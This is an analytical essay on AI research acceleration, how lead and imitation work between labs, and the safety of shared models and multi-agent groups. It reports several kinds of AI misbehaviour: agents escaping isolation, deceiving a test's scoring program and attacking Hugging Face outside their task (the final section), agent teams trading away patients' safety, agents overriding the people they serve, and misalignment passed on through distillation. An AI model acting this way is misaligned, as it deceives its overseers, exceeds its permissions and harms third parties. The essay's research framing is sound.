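Cunningham and colleagues model this difference by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce goods and services. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into research, so whether algorithms accelerate doesn't depend on the broad ones. AI could keep getting better at improving training code while making slow progress at nursing or running a building site.

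Faster algorithmic progress accelerates AI's broad capabilities only if each improvement in algorithms keeps adding enough to them. Suppose that by the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, their efficiency is growing 1.6 times as fast as it was at the start. If a 1% improvement then adds only half as much to broad capabilities as it did at first, those capabilities grow at 0.8 times their original rate. AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy therefore grows more slowly, even though research has accelerated.

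Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably cover mathematics and most programming as well as AI research, because a program can check the results in all three. It could also spread to other work, because an AI good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help most in jobs where data is scarce.

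A general index like the ECI can't easily distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration, because benchmarks are easiest to build for tasks with clear answers. METR's measurement at Anthropic relies on a similar index, so it is better evidence of the narrow kind than of the broad kind.

### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues respond to worries about bottlenecks by arguing that a task holds back the rest only until AI can do it too. Under Amdahl's law, a job in which humans do one-fifth of the work can become at most five times faster. If AI takes over half of that human work, the limit rises to ten times, and if it then takes over half of what remains, the limit rises to twenty times.

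For growth to continue, the share of tasks done by humans has to keep falling by a steady percentage, for example from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Each step automates fewer tasks than the last, but the tasks left are likely to be the hardest to automate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process for AI research. Better technology makes AI more efficient at the tasks it already does, and it also lets AI take over new ones. For each 1% improvement in technology, the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. The tasks are complementary, so σ is below 1. Once AI's own work is abundant, people's work sets the limit, and each 1% improvement in technology raises research output by

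μ / (1 − σ) percent

Progress accelerates only if this is greater than β, the measure of diminishing returns, assuming that researchers do not duplicate one another's work. With β at 1, the usual estimate for AI software, and σ at 0.5, μ must exceed 0.5, which means that a doubling of the technology has to cut the human share by about 30% or more. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, like left and right shoes, σ is zero and a doubling has to cut the human share by more than half. AI also has to become efficient enough at the tasks it already does, or those tasks become the bottleneck instead.

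There is no good estimate of μ. The model also deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is the limit that Whitfill and Wu studied. Even very fast automation of researchers' tasks would not remove that limit.

The same arithmetic applies to the wider economy, where the remaining human tasks include physical work and decisions that the law reserves for people. If 5% of a process can't speed up, the whole process can become at most twenty times faster. Companies can sometimes redesign a process to avoid the slow step. Technologik gives the example of Indian drug makers in the 1990s, which found much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs but still needed years of trials and regulatory work before they changed the industry.

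### Explosive growth from ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, whereas the usual forecast, as *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* describes it, is an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". They estimate that research spending accounted for only about a fifth of US labor productivity growth since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

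This is a good argument about where AI companies will find customers, but less convincing about acceleration. The historical figure is an average over all kinds of research, and some kinds strengthen the loop much more than others. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating general research contributes less to acceleration than automating production, but automating chip research contributes far more.

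An earlier paper makes a more general case for growth through broad automation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from AI that can replace human workers in most or all tasks. An economy can't produce more people by investing in them, but it can build more AI workers, and these add to the output that pays for the next ones. In their simplest model, which has no new technology at all, output grows by more than 30% a year if

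c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From computing prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which is not unusual for a Western country.

That cost covers computing but not a robot's body, so the calculation is much less useful for physical work. More importantly, the model assumes AI can already replace nearly all workers, so it estimates how fast an economy could grow once the bottlenecks are gone, not how soon they will go. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, and list regulation and shortages of land and energy among the things that could prevent it.

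Epoch AI later built GATE, a much more detailed simulation of AI automation with more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*. Gundlach and colleagues list GATE among the forecasts that assume algorithms improve smoothly regardless of how much computing power is available. If the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, such forecasts will be too optimistic about progress once the supply of chips stops growing quickly.

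### What the economic figures measure

So far, the measured effects of AI on the economy are small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Cunningham and colleagues report that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. US labor productivity has been growing by almost 2% a year.

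These answers suggest that the loop in which AI raises output across the economy and the extra output pays for more chips is still weak. They may miss some of the benefit, since Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots are worth much more to their users than AI companies earn from them, but benefits that nobody pays for don't help fund more chips.

The survey is less relevant to the loop inside AI companies. Investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, and because they expect future profits, they can fund that loop for some time even if the rest of the economy grows little.

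Erdil and Barnett forecast that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it fully automated research. In AI research, the order so far looks more like the reverse, since AI has sped up research at Anthropic while most executives in the survey have yet to notice any effect on their own firms. But the forecast was about full automation, and people still do part of the research at Anthropic. The survey also doesn't measure the software loop inside a lab.

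## How improvements pass between firms and when a leader pulls away

A better training method can reach a rival lab long before it changes the rest of the economy, because the rival already has the chips and researchers to use it. Hanson expected such leaks to keep any competitor from getting far ahead. There is now considerable evidence on how the leaks happen, although some of the most detailed comes from companies describing their own competitors.

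A leaked improvement narrows the gap between firms only when it helps followers more than it helps the leader. Some labs have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a technique that helps everyone equally leaves that tenfold gap unchanged.

### How gains reach rivals

Copying published or partly published ideas takes months. DeepMind at first revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, which scored about 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with a tenth of the computing power used for o1. Anthropic is rumored to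 have reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Rivals benefit just from learning that a method works, since they can then concentrate on it. But even a follower that got the whole recipe on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders also learn from the papers that DeepSeek and others publish.

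People take methods with them when they change jobs. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others have left universities and small labs for the largest labs. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for purchasing power, so staff moves may well help the leaders more than the followers. Nobody seems to have measured how long methods take to spread this way. It could be as short as a notice period, though one person rarely knows a whole method, and the new employer still has to train a model.

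Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The labs collected answers to train on and used Claude to write practice tasks and grade other models' work.

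The number of exchanges then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's prompts made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and the company used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). If both are right, one company's best public model helped train a competitor's model in just over five weeks.

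It is harder to say how much distillation contributes. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, but their advisory gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by the middle of that year. Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computing power a lab needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. The gains also shrink when the student model is small. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Even the US think tank SCSP, which wants stronger defenses against distillation, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that no one can tell from benchmark scores how much is due to distillation and how much to the Chinese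 labs' own engineering.

A rival can also use the leader's model to research and develop its own, so recursive improvement can extend across firms. The three agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build the infrastructure for developing its models and to advance its research on model architecture.

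The delay here is the time the leader keeps a model to itself. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but never opened it to the general public. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates has about the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, went on sale on June 9. Anthropic's researchers therefore had a tool of this quality for about fifteen weeks before their competitors could buy one.

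Labs also share suppliers. A chipmaker that uses AI to design a faster chip will want to sell it to every lab that can pay, and cloud companies rent similar machines to competitors. Contractors who write practice tasks for training can sell much the same tasks to several labs. There is little public evidence on how long these improvements take to reach other labs, but the delays should be short for labs that have enough money and aren't restricted by export controls. Illicit suppliers overlap too. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared suppliers help followers stay competitive, but they do little to close the gap if the leader can buy ten times as much.

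Finally, some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Firms that use these models trail the best closed model only by as much as the open models do. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the kind of low-level chip code that AlphaEvolve improved for Google. Any lab with enough hardware to run Kimi K3 can use it to write kernels that make its own experiments cheaper.

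### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the latest measurement of how far open models lag, from December 3, 2026. It uses an index that the firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On that date, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

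By coincidence, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) had extended the trend on a related Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would vanish on December 3 too. Dborin rightly doubted this prediction, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

Most other measurements put open models more than three months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. That method counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag becomes six months. In cybersecurity, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.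 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a different set of tests in October.

The choice of test matters because developers can train for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The gap also changes with each release. SCSP's chart of the American and Chinese frontiers shows a difference of about 26 index points in September 2023, 3 when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and 9 by that November. A single measurement can therefore reflect who released a model last more than who is gaining.

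The gaps between the leading closed labs are smaller. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1, and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place.

All of these figures count from a model's public release, which understates the lead inside a lab. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, came out on November 4 and scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are as close as they seem, open models had passed Mythos Preview by then at the latest. That was seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than eight months after its staff could first use it. On the day it is released, an open model can therefore be two months behind the best public model and several months further behind what the leader's researchers have been using.

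### What the leaders hold back

Labs try to slow the leaks. Besides redacting METR's report, Anthropic tries to hide Claude's raw reasoning, which is especially valuable for distillation. This only partly works. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

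Keeping the whole model private is more effective. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Holding a model back blocks two of the fastest channels, distillation and the sale of coding agents. The company loses sales, but its own research doesn't slow because its researchers can still use the model.

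Computing power is even harder to copy. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI doubts that imitation and distillation can make up for a difference that large. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the results. Automated research makes the advantage larger, because computing power also determines how many automated researchers a lab can run. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the ratio of computing power stays the same.

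Revenue pays for the next round of chips. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so one leader can outgrow another even if both stay far ahead of the followers.

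Cheap open models threaten that income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Epoch AI notes that most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. Anthropic's growth also suggests that many customers will pay a lot for a model that is a few months ahead.

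### A simple model of catching up

A small model helps to show when a leader pulls away. It is only an illustration, with round numbers. Let D be the leader's lead in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leader gains g_L points a year, and the follower would gain g_F points a year without copying anyone. A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so suppose that copying adds λ points a year for each point of the gap. The gap then changes at the rate

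dD/dt = g_L − g_F − λD

and it settles where copying exactly makes up for the difference in pace:

D = (g_L − g_F)/λ

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower gains 7 unaided, and λ is 1. The gap settles at 7 points. From then on the follower also gains 14 points a year, half of them by copying. The leader needs six months to gain 7 points, so the follower is six months behind.

| Case | Leader's pace | Follower's unaided pace | λ | Gap | Lag |
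|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | 7 | 1 | 7 points | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 28 | 7 | 1 | 21 points | 9 months |
| Both double their pace | 28 | 14 | 1 | 14 points | 6 months |
| Copying becomes half as fast | 14 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 points | 12 months |

If only the leader automates its research and doubles its pace, the gap eventually triples in points but grows by only half in months, because the leader gains the same number of points in half the time. The gap would widen gradually, to about 16 points after one year and about 19 after two. If both firms double their pace, perhaps because the follower buys the leader's coding agents, the lag stays at six months but the gap in points doubles.

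These results depend heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year and OpenAI 14.3, but Moonshot's figure includes whatever it copied. A 7-point gap could mean that the follower makes no progress of its own and λ is 2, in which case a leader that doubled its pace would still be only six months ahead. It could also mean that the follower gains 10.5 points a year unaided and λ is 0.5, in which case the same doubling would increase the lag to 15 months. The second follower falls further behind, despite making more progress on its own, because it has less access to the leader's new gains.

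The model also assumes that copying speeds up in proportion to the gap, without limit, so the lag can never exceed 1/λ, or one year when λ is 1, however fast the leader moves. Real followers need chips and time for training runs, so their copying speed must have some limit. If the leader moved faster than that limit, the gap would keep growing.

The most questionable assumption is that being ahead does nothing for the leader's pace. A lead brings in customers, whose money buys chips, and it gives the lab's researchers better tools than anyone else has. Suppose each point of the lead adds κ points a year to the leader's pace. The equation becomes

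dD/dt = g_L − g_F − (λ − κ)D

With κ at 0.5 and the other starting values unchanged, the gap settles at 14 points instead of 7. If κ is as large as λ, the gap never settles, and the leader pulls away for good. Whether a leader pulls away therefore depends less on its speed than on whether its lead speeds up its own research more than it speeds up rivals' copying.

### Whether to trade or improve oneself

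Ben Hoffman's earlier model, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, starts from a project's choice between working on itself and earning money. Bostrom's picture of a single winner assumes that an AI would improve fastest by working on itself. Hoffman asks what happens if it could sometimes improve faster by trading.

In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence depends on its software S, which the project has to design for itself, and its hardware H, which it can buy:

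X = S^α · H^β

X stands for intelligence, or for anything that rises with it. The project spends a share A of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware. Intelligence rises fastest when

A = α/(α + β)

Making software 1% better raises X by α percent, and adding 1% more hardware raises it by β percent, so the project should divide its effort between them in the ratio α to β. If software and hardware matter equally, it should put half its effort into each. The price of hardware doesn't affect this split. If the price halves, the project gets twice as much hardware for the same effort.

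By this reasoning, even an AI that was very good at improving itself would trade a lot with the outside world. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a project that needs little from anyone else, but it doesn't rule out a single winner. If labs share or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can build a leading AI. If labs keep them secret, their software work produces gains that nobody else has, and the most advanced project may pull well ahead while still trading with others.

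Hoffman also considers a project that borrows money for hardware, which frees its AI to work on software. If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend all its time on private improvement once outside funding matches the value of its own work. Today's investor-funded labs face a similar choice when they decide how many chips to use for serving customers and how many for research.

The model leaves out copying, which makes private work look more valuable than it may be. A lab gets less of a lead from discovering a method that it expects rivals to reproduce within months than from one it can keep secret for years. The model also assumes that any project can buy any amount of hardware at the going price. When chips are scarce, a lab that has already reserved most of the supply has an advantage that its rivals can't remove by trading.

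### Whether automated research will concentrate power

Automated research could make copying harder. Researchers who change jobs take what they know to a rival, but as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer of a lab's methods may be in the heads of people who could leave. Copying would also be much harder if progress came from thousands of small improvements that agents had found and tested inside one company. By contrast, competitors could start building reasoning models as soon as they heard about o1, because the main idea was simple to state. In the catch-up model, both changes would lower λ just as automation was raising the leader's pace.

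But AI can also do the copying. An agent that can run a lab's own experiments can try to reproduce a competitor's published method, and Alibaba's use of Claude suggests that followers already get some of this help from the leader. If coding agents speed up imitation as much as invention, λ rises along with g_L, and a faster leader does not necessarily gain a longer lead, measured in time.

So far, the record for released models favors the view that gains will spread. OpenAI and Google have stayed close to Anthropic despite the speed-up that METR found there, and the best open model was about three months behind in December 2026. If automated research were already letting one company pull away, these figures should show some sign of it. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because they leave out models that companies use only internally, where a widening lead would appear first.

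Improvements also spread less widely than the number of firms suggests. The companies that share the lead all have enormous computing budgets, and the followers depend on them for much of what they copy. That gives the leaders some control over how fast improvements spread. A lab can decide when to sell its best model, though it can't easily stop people from leaving or rivals from guessing how its products work.

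Competition pushes a leading lab to sell its models early. A lab that keeps a model back loses customers to whoever offers something nearly as good, and the models it does sell soon compete with much cheaper open-weight imitations. This pressure weakens if investors will fund research without waiting for sales, or if the model is more valuable for doing research than as a product. In either case, a lab could reasonably sell last year's model and keep this year's for itself. Anthropic did something like this for fifteen weeks with Mythos Preview, although concern about misuse may explain the delay at least as well as any wish to stay ahead.

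The most likely near-term outcome is that a few rich companies stay within months of one another, with a larger group some months behind them. This is far from both a single winner and the widely shared progress that Hanson described. It could become less stable as research speeds up, because the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. The open models are now roughly 8 index points behind the leader, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the whole industry doubled its pace and the lag in months didn't change, followers would be using models about 16 points behind the leader's.

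## How flaws spread through shared models and groups of agents

Companies that catch up by training their models on the outputs of a leader's model may copy its flaws along with its abilities. A test of one model doesn't show how many others have the same flaw, and it can miss problems that appear only when many agents work together.

### What a model inherits from its teacher

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's. Students also became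 misaligned after training on numbers, computer code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using an open-weight Qwen model and 10,000 lists of numbers. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it learned from a teacher model that preferred wolves, the figure rose to as much as 50.4%. But it was only about 13% when the researchers tested the model without the standard instruction that had opened every training example. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters instead of adding a small set of new ones. A preference for dolphins never transferred.

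The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student having started as the same model. Suppose the teacher differs from that starting model by a small change Δ in its parameters. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how strongly the output responds to each parameter. If the student learns to match that output by reducing the squared error, its parameters change by

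ηJᵀJΔ

where η sets the size of the training step. The product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the training data is about. Nothing guarantees this for a student that started as a different model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats works much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the new behavior. The vectors seem largely specific to each model, since applying OLMo's vector for a trait to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

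Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found some in small models. When the teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When they came from two families with different architectures, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different models took so much training that the student's language ability was damaged. A different base model greatly weakens the effect but doesn't reliably prevent it. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they retrained all the parameters, so the conditions for subliminal learning are still in dispute.

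Companies don't normally train their models on lists of random numbers. In *Imprinting*, a separate team, Tang and Yen (2026), used data much closer to ordinary practice. They trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept a risk of harm to people when this served a business goal, and another copy to avoid such risks. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They used these answers to train student models built on other base models, then gave the students management decisions to make.

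IBM's Granite model avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, and 28.1% after learning from the other one. For an older Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The teachers were 31 points apart, so most of the difference passed to the students. Teachers built from a Mistral model had less influence, and almost none on Granite.

Ordinary checks would probably have missed the change. The students improved on the kind of questions they had trained on, and standard tests of whether they refused harmful requests showed no consistent difference between them. Much of the influence came from the roughly 2% of positions in the teachers' answers where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving these out of training reduced the gap by 59% for Granite but only 29% for the older Qwen model. Tang and Yen also found that later safety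 training on examples of safe answers made the students less cautious, while training them to prefer better answers over worse ones made them more cautious but didn't remove the teacher's effect.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment can spread even when the student writes all of its own training text and the teacher only scores the words. Filtering the text can't solve this because the teacher writes none of it. The teacher and student started as the same model, which is more likely inside one lab than between rivals. Training on good examples from almost any subject brought most of the misaligned models close to normal, so open misalignment may be easier to remove than the subtler shift that Tang and Yen produced.

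These results suggest that flaws would pass more strongly between generations of models at one lab than between competitors. Distillation across companies could still spread flaws. It could also spread good traits, since the cautious teacher made its students more cautious. None of these experiments shows that a commercial model has inherited a flaw from a competitor's model.

### Many products built on one model

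A company that builds its product directly on someone else's model can get the model's flaws without any distillation. Suppose that 100 companies sell products that each mishandle 1% of situations. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more products mishandle a given situation is less than one in ten million. If all the products run on one model and fail in the same situations, all 100 fail together in 1% of situations. In both cases, a company that tested only its own product would find a 1% error rate.

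Real products fall between these extremes because companies add their own instructions, data and tools. These additions make the products' errors less alike, but they can also hide a shared flaw. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, changing the opening instruction made an acquired trait nearly disappear, so one company could find nothing wrong with a model that misbehaves in another company's product.

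There is some direct evidence that copies of one model make the same choice when they should spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had a job to finish and a choice of two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When all of them saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option in all 24 trials, so six jobs got done when eight could have been. Copies of a model given the same information can still answer differently, but they all have the same probability of giving each answer, so they need some source of difference to divide up the work.

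*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares agents with people who received the same warning. The agents tended to avoid the emptier road, which made the whole group worse off. More than half of the 240 people averaged under 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. But when agents on the same model received a tip without the warning, they split almost evenly between the roads. Sharing a model therefore doesn't always make agents crowd together, and they may do so only after a particular piece of news.

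Both experiments study copies of one model, not separate products companies have adapted from it. They show how correlated failure could arise, but can't show how common it is across an industry.

An advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a flaw for every customer at once. This works only if the developer runs the model, since developers can't update copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

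### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of lesser agents, in which case tests of the individual agents will never detect it. In the paper's example, four agents can together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One plans the report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis.

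This can happen before any single model becomes generally intelligent only if individual models stay uneven in their skills. That premise was stronger in December 2025, when the paper came out. The paper cites a limit of under three hours on the software tasks most models could complete, but models now generally beat people at much longer optimization problems. A single general model with the right tools could also fill all four roles in the financial example.

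The argument from cost supports the hypothesis better. Even if one expensive model can do everything, many companies will use a cheaper one for routine work and send only the hard parts to the expensive one. Agents also need ways to find one another and exchange work, and common standards for this already exist. Adoption could still be slow, which would keep the network of agents sparse and delay any general intelligence that might emerge from it.

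Evidence on whether agents coordinate well is mixed. *Distributional AGI Safety* expects groups of agents to have advantages over human organizations, since agents can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with every member directly. OpenAI used many agents together for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites other work in which a single agent often matched a group of copies, and in which coordination reduced accuracy on step-by-step tasks.

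A patchwork made mostly of copies of a few strong models, with different tools and permissions, seems more likely than one made of true specialists. It would also be hard to recognize. The paper suggests watching for tasks that groups of agents regularly complete but their members can't complete alone, though it says there may be no clear moment when the patchwork arrives. People could also be part of it, doing narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the goals.

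### Why groups did worse than single agents

A group can be capable and still behave less safely than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine (one manager and eight programmers). One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

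With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of agents than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team of agents will behave from how strong the model is or how its teams did on another task.

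Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the programmers mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm, or fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of the gap in the recommender task.

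Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the single agent's level. It also worked for most models on the recommender, though teams using Opus 4.6 still trailed by 8 points. On a set of consulting tasks, the same combination did best with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap there.

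All of these agents ran on Claude models, and the study treats the single agent's choice as the right one. That standard is reasonable for alignment training, but a hospital manager might not always agree with it.

The teams in that study at least had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues looked at agents that served different people and competed for something they all needed. They built 77 scenarios and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator that served everyone with a team of separate agents that could message one another. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome:

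| What the agents shared | One coordinator | Separate agents | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | A rule against offering urgent patients anything but a same-day visit |

The coordinator had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, but missing information only partly explained the teams' failures. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived in several calls, the responsible Opus 5 agent had all the urgent facts for 57% of the patients it failed to book in time. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3% of the time and beat the coordinator.

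Larger groups had more trouble sharing the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial. Trials with this interference usually produced better results overall, so a group can improve its total output by overriding the people some of its agents serve.

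In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honored one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the final order almost always had a message about the request, but often hadn't read it yet. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 trials and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the trials unchanged. Letting only a team lead place the order made almost no difference, although a lead had helped with the computing budget.

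These remedies therefore depend on the setting, and most require someone with authority over the whole group. Agents from rival companies have no common manager, so the platforms and markets they use would have to provide an equivalent, through rules that so far exist mostly as proposals.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened.

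Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They worked together to deceive the program that scored the test, and the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how that program worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

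Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This supports the patchwork hypothesis's claim that a group can do more than any of its members. It gives much less support to the idea of complementary specialists, because about 95% of the agents ran on a single unreleased model. Most of the gain must have come from working in parallel and sharing what they found.

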